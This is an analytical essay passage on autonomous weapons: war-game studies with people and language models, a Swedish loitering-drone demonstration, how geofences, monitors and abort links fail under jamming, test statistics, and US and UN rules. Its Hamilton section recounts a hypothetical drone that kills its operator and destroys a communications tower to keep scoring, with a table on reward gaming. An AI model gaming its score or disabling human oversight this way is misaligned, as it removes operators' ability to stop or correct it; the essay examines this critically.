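The two groups did not differ significantly in the average intensity of their first responses, their choice of targets, or how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. In discussion, they looked for ways to talk to Purple's leaders and slow the crisis. CSIS takes this as evidence against the idea that AI is inherently escalatory. It adds that AI could reduce tension by giving leaders better information, and that senior leaders are unlikely to hand every decision to an algorithm.

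The study addresses the worry that a warning system might mistake routine activity for an attack. Wars are rare, so software that has learned from past data should usually predict something less dramatic. This is the base-rate argument again, and it works well for software that estimates probabilities. It doesn't apply to a turret with a fixed rule to fire at fast objects, because that rule doesn't account for how rare attacks are.

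One difference was statistically significant. In the third round, the players who didn't know about Purple's AI chose harsher conventional attacks, which they hoped would end the crisis, while the others kept to limited strikes. CSIS suggests that states may escalate inadvertently when they test a rival to find out what its machines can do. This resembles the confusion over the blockade in RAND's game.

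However, that result could easily be due to chance. The study reports six such comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, six independent comparisons would produce at least one false positive about 26% of the time if knowing about Purple's AI made no difference.

The findings of no difference are also weak because the groups were so small. If not knowing about Purple's AI doubled the share of players who chose an aggressive response, from 30% to 60%, an ordinary significance test with 14 or 15 players in each group would miss that difference more than half the time. Even the first round showed some hints of a difference, which the averages hid. Players who knew about Purple's AI chose the mildest responses ten times, compared with four times in the other group, whose choices clustered in the middle of the scale. CSIS acknowledges that it needs more players, more of them from outside the United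 States, and a comparison group whose rival has no AI at all.

Without that comparison group, the experiment can test only whether *knowing about* a rival's AI changes what people do, not whether AI makes a crisis more dangerous. The organisers had also fixed Purple's moves in advance, so it would escalate whatever Green did. No machine could respond to another, so a flash war could not have happened in the game. CSIS found that experienced people stay fairly calm when they have time to talk. That is reassuring about national leaders, but it is almost no evidence of how two automated turrets on opposite banks of a river would react to each other.

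### Language models playing governments

Researchers have increasingly replaced human players with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They can then run a game hundreds of times, which solves the problem of small samples, but it is unclear what the results measure.

The results vary widely. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, a researcher named Payne found that models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulations. In a similar test it describes, the models found ways out of the crisis for two rounds. Then the organisers told one side to settle a long-standing dispute on its own terms, and the models soon used nuclear weapons. If one sentence of instructions can change the result this much, a figure like 95% is evidence about a particular set-up rather than a general tendency of AI.

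Models can also be more cautious than people. *Artificial Instinct*, by Jaffer and Jones, describes a simulated conflict over Taiwan in which the human players kept escalating and were willing to confront China directly, while the AI played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation. *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, found that models playing Russia tended to behave too rationally and could underrepresent leaders' psychology and political volatility, even with extra guidance about Russian priorities. Such models would be a poor guide to how a frightened government behaves.

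These studies matter for governments that want advice from a language model in a crisis, but they are much less relevant to a drone or a turret. A language model playing a president reads a description of the situation and writes what to do next. The software in a turret only checks whether a radar track or a camera image meets certain conditions. The politics of Taiwan don't affect its output, and rewording a prompt can't make it more cautious. Whether it fires at a gull depends on its sensors, its training images and the limits its makers set, all of which engineers can examine by testing the weapon itself.

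## Testing and limiting an autonomous drone: the Swedish demonstration of January 2026

In January 2026 a small drone searched a snowy test range in Sweden, ranked the vehicles it found and dropped an explosive on one, an armoured engineering vehicle. The arms maker BAE Systems Bofors staged the demonstration with software from Scaleout, a company founded by Uppsala University researchers in 2018. Because this drone has flown, unlike the weapons in war games, engineers can measure how often it fails and work out what would stop it.

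### What the companies showed

The drone came from the Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition (ALMA) programme. A loitering munition is a drone that searches an area for a target before it attacks. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* puts the search at about 200 seconds and the whole mission at under 320.

People still controlled a good deal, according to Amir (2026) in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. They set the mission's parameters, and someone pressed a button to start it. A pilot stood by to take over but never did, and the drone stayed connected throughout. According to the full headline, the drone also relied on a human-drawn map, which suggests a geofence, though the article doesn't describe one.

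The companies' own accounts are less complete. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* says that the drone distinguished several types of target, chose between them according to the mission's requirements, and needed no continuous radio link to adjust its path. This is compatible with Amir's account, since a drone can have a link without needing it. Amir notes that BAE's press release leaves out the strike.

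Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), a technical post from February, describes an "arctic strike demonstration" at Karlskoga, at −18 °C and in heavy fog, with "no network connection", although Karlskoga is about 800 kilometres south of the Arctic Circle. Tom's Hardware treats this and the BAE demonstration as separate events, but they may well be the same one, because Scaleout also describes the BAE demonstration as Arctic. The post's list of targets is evidence against this, because it includes missile launchers, command vehicles and radar vehicles but no engineering vehicle, unless one was standing in for a more valuable target.

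"NATO-backed" also needs explanation. NATO's start-up accelerator gave Scaleout 100,000 euros for a related project, but NATO has not ordered the drone. Nordic Defence Sector's *How the industrial giants will scale up* calls ALMA a concept. In the same article, the marketing director of BAE Systems Bofors says companies should test new technology under controlled conditions and set up proper safeguards before delivering it to soldiers.

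### From a camera image to a ranked list

The software described in Scaleout's post runs on a small Nvidia computer from the same family as the one in the Russian drones that struck Zaporizhzhia. An image-recognition model draws a box around each object and labels it with a class and a confidence score. Scaleout aims for a delay of at most 30 milliseconds, during which a drone flying at 20 metres a second moves 60 centimetres.

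A single camera can't measure distance directly, so the software calculates it from how large the object looks:

distance = focal length × real size ÷ size in the image

The focal length and image size are in pixels, and the real size is a stored value for that class of object. Scaleout reports an error of 0.5 to 5% for each image. After averaging many images, the software placed targets within one or two metres of their true position.

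Averaging reduces random errors, but it does not correct errors caused by misidentifying the target. Suppose the software mistakes a six-metre van 200 metres away for a 12-metre missile launcher. It will estimate the distance as 400 metres in every image, so the average will also be 400 metres. The drone might still hit the van, because it steers by the live picture at the end of its flight. But a rule based on the target's location, such as a geofence, would use the wrong location.

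Next, a formula gives each object a score, and the drone goes after the one with the highest. Scaleout hasn't published the formula's weights, so this example uses invented ones, with a target's military value counting for 70% and the software's confidence for 30%. A possible launcher, with a value of 1 and a confidence of 55%, scores 0.87. A lorry with a value of 0.5 and a confidence of 95% scores 0.64. The drone attacks the possible launcher, even though it is almost as likely to be something else. On a range where every vehicle is a target, this wastes a munition at worst, but in a city the supposed launcher may be a mobile crane.

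If the target disappears, the drone flies to its last known position and keeps looking. This is sensible over open snow, but among apartment blocks the drone may be searching the wrong street, because a van travelling at 40 kilometres an hour can be 220 metres away after 20 seconds.

### Which limits would survive in a jammed city?

The standby pilot and the constant connection both need radio, so jamming could remove both safeguards at once. It would not affect the start button or the mission settings, because people use them before take-off. But these give people less control than they seem to, because the person who presses the button can judge only what is in the area at that moment, and a pedestrian can walk more than 400 metres in 320 seconds.

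The pilot did not have to intervene in the January flight, which is evidence that the drone could find a vehicle without help. The flight does not show whether a pilot could have stopped a mistaken attack in time, or whether the drone would have behaved safely without its link.

Scaleout did cut a connection in June, in a demonstration for the Swedish Air Force. Tom's Hardware reports that a ground computer kept recognising objects and learning from new images while offline, then sent its records once the link was restored. This is a useful result about the software, but a ground computer that loses its link does not pose the danger that an armed drone would.

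### Safeguards and how they fail

The software enforces a geofence by comparing the drone's position with stored map coordinates and turning the drone back or locking its weapon at the boundary. This check depends on an accurate position. Scaleout lists GPS drift among its sources of error, so its drone apparently used satellite navigation, whose signals an enemy can jam or imitate. A drone that receives false signals can cross the boundary while its software still places it inside.

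Engineers can leave a margin for error, but in an area the size of a city block the margin takes up much of the space. If the permitted area is a square 200 metres on each side and the drone's estimated position may be off by 50 metres, it can safely attack only in the inner 100 by 100 metres, a quarter of the area. A fixed-wing drone also has to start turning before it reaches the boundary, because at 20 metres a second and a 45-degree bank its turning radius is about 41 metres.

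A time limit is harder to defeat, because a timer needs neither radio nor coordinates. It keeps a lost drone from searching for hours, and it limits how much the scene can change after a person last looked at it. When the time runs out, however, the drone is still in the air with explosives on board. It needs enough battery to reach a safe place, or it will come down somewhere in the city. Disarming it first would help, but the explosives would still be a danger to whoever finds it.

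Restricting a drone to certain classes of target also works better in some places than in others. Few civilians own radar vehicles or missile launchers, so a drone that may attack only those is much safer than one that attacks lorries. Armoured engineering vehicles are a riskier class to target in a city, because many carry a dozer blade or a digging arm, as do the machines that clear rubble after an air raid. A vehicle's class also doesn't show which side it belongs to. Russia and Ukraine both use armoured vehicles of Soviet design, so a drone could identify the model correctly and still destroy a vehicle from its own side.

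Engineers can't check every possible response of an image-recognition model, because its behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers. But they can pair it with a much simpler program that compares a few measurements with fixed limits and overrides the model when a limit is crossed. This monitor might force the drone to climb if it is too low, or lock the weapon if the model's confidence drops below 90%. Engineers can test such a program thoroughly, and sometimes prove mathematically that it will always respond correctly.

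But a monitor can act only on what it measures. If the recognition model labels a fire engine as a launcher with 97% confidence, and the fire engine is inside the geofence, every measurement is within its limit and the attack goes ahead. A second model that looks for people could prevent some of these attacks, but it would also be a learned model and would make errors of its own.

An abort command lets a person stop the attack, but it fails if the radio fails or if nobody notices the mistake in time. Over the last 200 metres at 20 metres a second, an operator has ten seconds to see that something is wrong, decide and press the button. The command also needs a secret code to prevent the enemy from calling off every attack.

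A drone controlled by an abort command continues its attack unless it receives that command. A force can instead require the drone to stop unless it receives a message of approval, which is clearly safer for people on the ground when the radio fails. But a jammer would then protect anything near it from attack, and armies want autonomous drones largely because they can operate despite jamming.

The same dilemma comes up in deciding what a drone should do when it loses its link:

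- If it carries on, the enemy's jammer removes human control at the moment when the drone is closest to its target.
- If it flies home, the jammer has defeated it, and it needs a reliable position to find the way.
- If it circles and waits, it uses up its battery and gives the defenders time to shoot it down.
- If it lands, it leaves explosives in the street.

Scaleout builds for the first option. The title of TechRadar's interview with its chief executive, Andreas Hellander, sums up the company's philosophy: *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection not assuming more connectivity*. A compromise would be to let the drone finish an attack only if a person had approved that particular target before the link failed, and only within about 30 seconds of the failure. Otherwise it would return home. The drone would lose some targets, but jamming would no longer cause it to choose its own.

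Several safeguards are much stronger than one if they fail independently. If three independent checks each miss one dangerous attack in ten, all three miss only one in 1,000. But a geofence, a flight home and an estimate of the target's position may all rely on the same satellite signals. If there is a 5% chance that jamming defeats all three at once, the combined failure rate is about 5.1%, roughly fifty times higher than if they were independent. A timer is worth adding because it doesn't need those signals, even though it is the crudest of the safeguards.

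### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose a drone fails with probability *p* on each flight, and the flights are independent. The chance of *n* flights without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For small *p* the solution is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, a run of this length with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time.

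| Flights without a failure | The failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The January strike belongs in the first row. Even that row overstates the evidence, because the rule assumes that every flight is reported, and Scaleout and BAE have not published how many flights they made or how many went wrong. A single published success can't show that the drone is reliable. A drone that succeeds only 30% of the time has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, and a promotional film needs only one. There is no sign that the companies made repeated attempts and showed only a success.

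To show that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 flights without a failure. At 320 seconds each, one drone would have to fly for 267 hours, or 11 days without a break. An army that plans to buy the weapon in large numbers could afford this, and most flights could use a dummy warhead. If one flight failed, the testers would need about 4,750 flights in total.

A drone that passes would still not be safe in the everyday sense. If it fails exactly once in 1,000 sorties on average, an army that flies 5,000 sorties should expect about five failures and has less than a 1% chance of having none. Whether five is acceptable depends on whether the drones crash in a field or hit people waiting for a bus. Testers therefore need to count dangerous failures separately. They also need to include things the drone must not hit, because a test without them gives no evidence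 that the drone would avoid them.

### A new city, a new season, a new trick

The calculation also assumes that future flights resemble the tests. If only 30 of the 3,000 flights took place on rainy nights, all without failure, then the upper limit on the failure rate for an assault in those conditions is about 10%, not 0.1%.

Hellander makes the same point about places, saying in TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems* that a model trained in the desert won't work well in a city. Scaleout says the fog in Sweden also caused problems for the recognition software, but gives no figures for missed targets or false alarms.

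An enemy weakens the inference from test results more than the weather does, because a defender looks for the drone's weak points, as residents of Zaporizhzhia did with their plastic sheeting. If one trick makes the software fail every time, defenders will put it on every vehicle within a week, however many tests the drone has passed.

Scaleout's answer is to retrain the software in the field. Through a method known as federated learning, each unit trains the model on its own images and shares only the resulting changes to the model. Hellander envisages several new versions in a single day. This could be an advantage against camouflage, but the software used in an evening attack would differ from the version that passed the tests, and there would not be time to fly 3,000 trials with each new version.

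The earlier tests would still provide some evidence, since an update may change very little. Engineers can also run each new version on thousands of stored images within minutes and reject it if it does worse. But the stored images can't include a trick the enemy has just invented. Sharing updates also means that a bad one reaches every unit. An enemy who knows how the system learns could deliberately show it misleading objects, an attack called data poisoning. Scaleout sells a toolkit that simulates this kind of attack.

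### Drone boats that stopped, and one that didn't

Companies publicise successful tests, so most of what the public knows about failed ones comes from journalists. In August 2025 Reuters reported that a drone boat had stalled during a US Navy test off California the month before. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second drone boat hit its side, jumped over its deck and landed in the water. Two rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea, had built the boats. In an earlier test, a BlackSea boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain, who survived, into the sea.

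A source told Reuters that both accidents came from a mixture of software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from another supplier. Each system may have passed its own tests, but those tests would not have shown how the two behaved together. The Navy and the two boatbuilders declined to comment on the accidents. L3Harris, which supplied software for the July test, said it stood behind the safety of its product.

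In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal described failures at Anduril, an American maker of autonomous weapons. During a Navy exercise in May, more than a dozen drone boats using its software rejected their inputs and automatically went idle as a precaution. Sailors warned that this could have killed people. Idling is a reasonable response to an error on an empty lake, but a boat that stops without warning among other vessels is an obstacle, as the July collision showed. Choosing the right response is harder still for a drone over a city, because a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in midair.

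The newspaper also reported engine damage to Anduril's Fury jet during a ground test, and a 22-acre fire in Oregon after a test of an interceptor that rams other drones. Ukrainian soldiers stopped using the company's Altius attack drones in 2024 after finding that they crashed and missed their targets. Anduril replied that such problems are normal in weapons development and are not signs of fundamental flaws in its technology.

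That argument is partly convincing. A company that never fails a test is probably setting easy ones, and it is much better to discover a dangerous idle mode off California than in a war. But it doesn't cover Altius, which failed in combat, where soldiers were relying on it. A fix after a failed test also produces a new version, so the count of flights without a failure has to restart from zero.

### The drone that did not kill its operator

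The most famous story of a failed autonomous drone test describes a simulation that never took place. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who was in charge of AI testing for the US Air Force, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, the drone killed its human operator, who sometimes forbade an attack and so prevented it from earning points. After its trainers penalised it for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

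Hamilton soon said that he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment. Demarest (2023), in *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*, quotes the Air Force's statement that it was "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation". The correction has spread less widely than the story. An undated item on CTV.by, the website of a Belarusian television channel, presents the story as a real simulation and adds that nobody was hurt.

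The story does illustrate a real problem. Software can learn to maximise the score its designers wrote down in ways they didn't want. Suppose there are ten missile sites worth one point each, and the operator would forbid attacks on four of them. The table compares three scoring rules, each applied to a drone that obeys and to one that removes the operator's control at the start.

| What the drone does | Every site counts | Every site counts, minus 50 for killing the operator | Only approved sites count |
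|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Kills the operator | 10 | −40 | 0 |
| Destroys the tower | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The penalty in the middle column rules out one bad solution but still allows the next. Awarding points only for approved sites works better, because the drone then gains nothing by silencing the operator. But if the operator approves whatever the screen labels as a missile site, the drone can still earn more by labelling more things as missile sites.

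A program would discover such tricks only if it learned by trial and error in a simulation that included an operator and a tower to attack. Nothing in Scaleout's description suggests that its drone learns this way. It recognises objects, applies a formula that people wrote and steers towards the object the formula selects, so it cannot work out that its operator is in the way.

A badly specified goal can also do harm in that simpler kind of machine. If its scoring formula has no term for bystanders, a launcher beside a school scores the same as one in a forest, and a test that counts only hits on launchers will record a strike on either as a success.

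## Written rules: US Directive 3000.09 and the United Nations text of 2026

Written rules determine whether a weapons test has to count bystanders and who must approve the weapon afterwards. The most detailed public rules are in Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. They bind only the US military. In September 2026, 128 states agreed in Geneva on a non-binding text that covers far more armies.

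### What the American directive requires

The directive requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop, and the Department of Defense doesn't define "appropriate". If a turret has seven seconds to stop a jet drone, a commander could argue that switching on its automatic mode earlier that evening was enough human judgment. Human Rights Watch (2023), a campaign group, called the directive an inadequate response to the risks of autonomous weapons.

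The rules on testing are more demanding. A weapon has to work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, as the residents of Zaporizhzhia did with their plastic sheeting. Testers must also look for unexpected behaviour, and check after every later software change that the safety features still work. The directive requires "sufficient confidence" that failures will be rare, but sets no maximum failure rate. It makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing minimum standards. One office might accept 300 flights without a failure, which by the rule of three indicates a failure rate below 1%, while another might want 3,000 (below 0.1%), and both could say they had followed the directive.

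The weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. A drone without a radio link can't get that input, so it may carry on until its time runs out and must then break off. A sentence in the 2012 version also barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft from picking new targets after losing their link. The 2023 version omits it, although a weapon designed to pick targets in this situation would count as autonomous and would normally need special approval.

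That approval comes from three senior officials, who review an autonomous weapon before its formal development and again before soldiers receive it. Among other things, they check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. A scoring formula that ignores bystanders would be hard to defend in that review.

An approved weapon needs a new approval if its software, its targets, its surroundings or the enemy's likely countermeasures change substantially. A drone approved for the desert would probably need another review before fighting in a city. It is less clear whether a model that a unit retrained that morning counts as "substantially" different from the previous day's. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

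### Weapons that skip the review

Four kinds of weapon don't need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, whose targets an operator selects
- supervised defences of bases, ships and vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attack, if the weapon selects only objects
- supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles, again only against objects
- non-lethal weapons that affect objects without striking them, such as jammers.

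The rules on testing, human judgment, time and area still apply to all of them, but the three officials do not have to agree.

The exemption for defences is understandable, because ships have carried automatic guns against missiles for decades and a base under rocket fire can't wait for a committee's review. But the exemption also appears to cover Patriot, the weapon in the best documented cases of automated friendly fire. Patriot's errors over Iraq came from classification criteria that were far too broad and from too little information about friendly aircraft. An outside reviewer might notice problems like these.

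The exemption also covers the weapons most likely to meet an enemy's machines at machine speed. For bases and ships, the wording refers to *intercepting* an attack, which suggests shooting down a drone rather than firing back at the gun or vehicle that launched it. The wording for uncrewed vehicles has no such limit: it covers weapons that "select and engage materiel targets for defending" them, and an enemy turret is a materiel target. A robot that automatically fires at a turret to protect another robot might therefore be exempt from the review if an operator supervises it, though Pentagon lawyers may read the text more narrowly. Automatic return fire of this kind makes the exchange grow in the feedback model.

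A review might still miss the risk of an escalatory spiral. Officials examine one weapon at a time, but a spiral depends on how the enemy's weapons respond, and American testers can't obtain those weapons. They could instead test against a range of hypothetical opponents, including some that fire two shots for every one fired at them.

The exemption relies heavily on supervision. The glossary defines a supervised weapon as one whose operator can step in "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". With seven seconds from detection to impact, an operator would have little chance of stopping a turret's first burst, but might stop the second.

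Semi-autonomous weapons raise a different problem because their status depends on how the military intends to use them. Just Security points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. Commanders need approval to switch such a weapon to autonomous use, but this rule does not limit what the weapon itself can do, and a unit that is losing its radio links will be tempted to break it.

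### The revision of 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gave the deadline as early September. The Pentagon had not published a new version by late September, according to *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란*, the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo's account of a Washington Post investigation. The 2023 text appears to be the latest public version.

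Senator Ruben Gallego worried that a rushed update to the directive would endanger American and allied soldiers. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risk if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. According to Senator Gallego's office (2026), his six questions included how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, and whether the Pentagon had considered that an enemy might deliberately cause an accident with an autonomous weapon to get American forces expelled from the host country. For example, an enemy who learned what makes a turret fire could cause such an accident by flying a decoy over a crowded market.

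Other Pentagon documents point towards more autonomy and quicker approval. The targeting doctrine of April 2026 states that fast-moving wars and rivals' AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", NDTV reported. It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. In November Hegseth issued a memo to reform the slow approval process for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Many of those weapons already skip the senior review, so ordinary testing is the main check left and the easiest step to shorten. The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

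### Weapons free, tight and hold

The directive governs which weapons soldiers receive. On any given night, how readily an air defence fires depends more on a short order from its commander. American and other NATO forces use three such orders, called weapons control statuses:

- Under *weapons free*, a unit may fire at anything it has not identified as friendly.
- Under *weapons tight*, it may fire only at what it has identified as hostile.
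- Under *weapons hold*, it may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order.

The difference is very large where most objects can't answer an IFF query. Suppose 180 such objects fly near a city base one night, of which 30 are attack drones and 150 are harmless. The base uses the classification software from the earlier example, which catches 95% of hostile objects and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. Suppose also that one in ten of each kind flies straight at the base, and that the base fires whenever the order allows it.

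| Order | Attack drones fired at | Attack drones ignored | Harmless objects fired at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | 30 | 0 | 150 |
| Weapons tight | 28.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Weapons hold | about 3 | about 27 | 0.3 |

In this example, moving from *weapons free* to *weapons tight* cuts mistaken shots from 150 to three and lets through only one or two more drones, so *weapons free* is a terrible order for a city. It makes sense where a commander knows that nothing friendly or civilian is in the air, which is seldom true for long above a city.

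A commander can give different orders for different parts of the sky. The approach to a hospital's helicopter pad could be on *hold* at all times and the rest of the city on *tight*. During a raid, the air above a closed industrial port could be *free* for 20 minutes, after every friendly drone unit has confirmed that it is on the ground. The boundaries need margins, for the same reasons that a geofence does, and every battery has to learn about each change. A crew that misses the message ending the 20 minutes will keep firing at whatever flies past, so a sensible default is for *free* to expire by itself.

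The shootdowns of 2003 exposed a weakness in these orders. *Tight* requires positive identification, but the Patriot screen showed the Tornado as a positively identified missile. *Hold* permits self-defence, and the crew believed they were defending themselves. Neither order would necessarily have saved the aircraft. A soldier ordered to hold can at least check again before firing, but a turret in automatic mode follows only its settings. If its self-defence setting covers any fast object coming towards it, the turret will fire at a descending jet under all three orders.

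### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, over who decides when AI is reliable enough to use in a weapon. Anthropic's contract barred the military from using Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted the right to use it for any lawful purpose.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, and he did not object to them in principle. But he argued that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough to run such weapons and lack the judgment of trained soldiers, so supplying the models for this use would put troops and civilians at risk. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the weapons more reliable.

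The Pentagon's spokesman replied that it did not want to build autonomous weapons without human involvement. It objected to a private company dictating the terms of military operations. If a supplier can forbid one lawful use, commanders may learn during a battle that the supplier interprets its own terms more strictly than they do. Elected governments, not companies, are supposed to make such decisions.

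Anthropic and the Pentagon each had a point, but they were mostly arguing about different things. The Pentagon never tried to show that Claude could safely control a weapon. Anthropic's reply to the argument about authority was weaker, since a company that doesn't want its product in a weapon can decline to sell it, but can hardly expect to supervise its customer's wars. However, "any lawful purpose" is a weaker limit than it seems, because Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not an act of Congress, and the Pentagon can change it or waive its review. Trump ordered the revision just over three months later.

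On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally keeps for suppliers that a foreign enemy might exploit. Anthropic sued. In late March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation under another law while it considered the case. Both rulings were interim, and neither settled who should judge a model's reliability.

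The war with Iran began the day after Trump's order. American forces used Anthropic's chatbot to help identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to a Washington Post report relayed by Segye Ilbo. The contract apparently allowed this as long as people made the final decisions. A ban on fully autonomous weapons therefore covers little of how AI can be used in war. The targets were identified at an average rate of one every 86 seconds, and although many people can share the work, automation bias would be a serious danger at that pace.

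The dispute has little direct effect on turrets and small drones, which run compact image-recognition software rather than chatbots, but their suppliers face the same question. The army knows best where it will use a recognition model, but the model's makers know more about where it fails. The collision of drone boats off California showed that sometimes neither knows how the parts of a system will behave together.

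### The Geneva text of September 2026

The talks in Geneva took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts had spent three years on "a set of elements of an instrument", or building blocks for a possible agreement. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters report, describes a non-binding result that could lead to treaty negotiations. The group's report is dated 4 September, although the talks ran into the next morning. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed to "stop the clock" so that the delegates could finish.

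Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by its operator. In den Bosch stressed that theSystem's capability matters, not its purpose. The American exemption for semi-autonomous weapons, by contrast, depends on how the military intends to use the weapon. A drone that could choose its own targets would count as autonomous under paragraph 25 even if its owner's doctrine prohibited using it that way.

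In den Bosch's account of what counts as choosing a target distinguishes a particular formation from a whole category, which is nearly the same distinction as in the Pentagon's glossary.

The definition may be too broad in one respect. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a legal analysis, notes that earlier drafts required the parts to be "functionally integrated", while the final text requires only that they operate together. Under the final wording, almost any networked sensor could become part of a weapon. For example, if a city's traffic cameras sent data to a turret, they might need the legal review that international law requires for new weapons. The chair said the new wording meant the same as the old.

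The text requires people to exercise control and judgment so that attacks comply with the law. It includes measures for doing this, and others to reduce risks and keep people accountable. A week later, In den Bosch summarised these measures for a preparatory meeting, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. But the requirement is loose. Turkey put on record that it did not read the text as requiring constant direct human control, or as ruling out autonomous functions within limits that a person had authorised in advance. On that reading, a commander exercises control by switching a turret to automatic for the night.

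### What changed in the last two days

The draft was stricter at the start of the week, before in den Bosch removed a paragraph on 3 September. He explained that "shall" sounded too much like a treaty to some delegations, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. Austria regretted the loss, saying the paragraph had covered manufacturing among other things, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Switzerland called what was left the minimum basis for moving forward and warned against cutting any more.

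More cuts followed. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that states including Russia and the United States insisted on changes that weakened the text. The final version does not mention design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. It covers only international humanitarian law, which governs fighting in war, whereas the draft had covered international law in general. Reuters reported that the United States sought flexibility, including on human judgment.

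The Washington Post, as relayed by Segye Ilbo, cited anonymous sources who said American and Russian diplomats had rewritten the text over about 15 hours in a session closed to cameras and outside observers. The two countries each brought about ten legal experts, nearly twice as many as other delegations, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up. One deleted provision would have had a person review targets chosen by AI before an attack. Neither government answered the newspaper's questions. The claims about who proposed which cut come from unnamed sources, but Austria said openly that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

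The American position looks odd next to the Pentagon's own directive, which requires weapons to work as anticipated in realistic conditions and their technology to be auditable and explainable to the people who deal with it. The United States would have given up little by accepting similar words in a non-binding text. A plausible reason for refusing is that Washington can revise its directive whenever it likes, as it was doing that month, whereas words agreed in Geneva tend to reappear in treaties. In den Bosch also acknowledged that some delegations didn't think terms like "reliable" had an agreed meaning in the law of war. That complaint is fair, but lawyers could have defined the terms instead of deleting them.

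### The November conference

The full membership met for a five-day review conference in November, where Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. By September, 70 of the convention's 128 members, a majority, had already supported negotiations, according to a count by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots that Human Rights Watch cites. The proposal failed because the convention works by consensus, so any one member can block a decision.

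On 21 November the conference instead gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Reuters, in Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), described this as an agreement to hold talks. The Associated Press, in Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), wrote that the effort to set firm rules had stalled. Both descriptions are accurate. A binding treaty remains possible, but the states that cut the September text can also block the next text.

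Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as governments did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Willing states could then agree on much stronger rules. But the United States and Russia stayed out of both treaties and would probably stay out of a new one, so it might not bind the armies with the most autonomous weapons.

### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a special role in promoting the law of war, wants more specific limits. Since 2021 it has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users can't predict. It would limit what other autonomous weapons can attack, the area, duration and scale of their use, and their use where civilians are present. People would also have to supervise these weapons and be able to switch them off in time.

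The proposal's rules on targets build on an existing distinction in the law of war. An object can be a lawful target because of its nature, location, purpose or use, if destroying it gives a definite military advantage. A tank is a military objective by nature, while a petrol station can become one by use, for instance if army lorries fill up there. Even then, an attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The strike on the station in Zaporizhzhia could have been lawful only if the station served the army in some such way and the attackers had weighed the military advantage against the expected harm to the people likely to be there in the afternoon.

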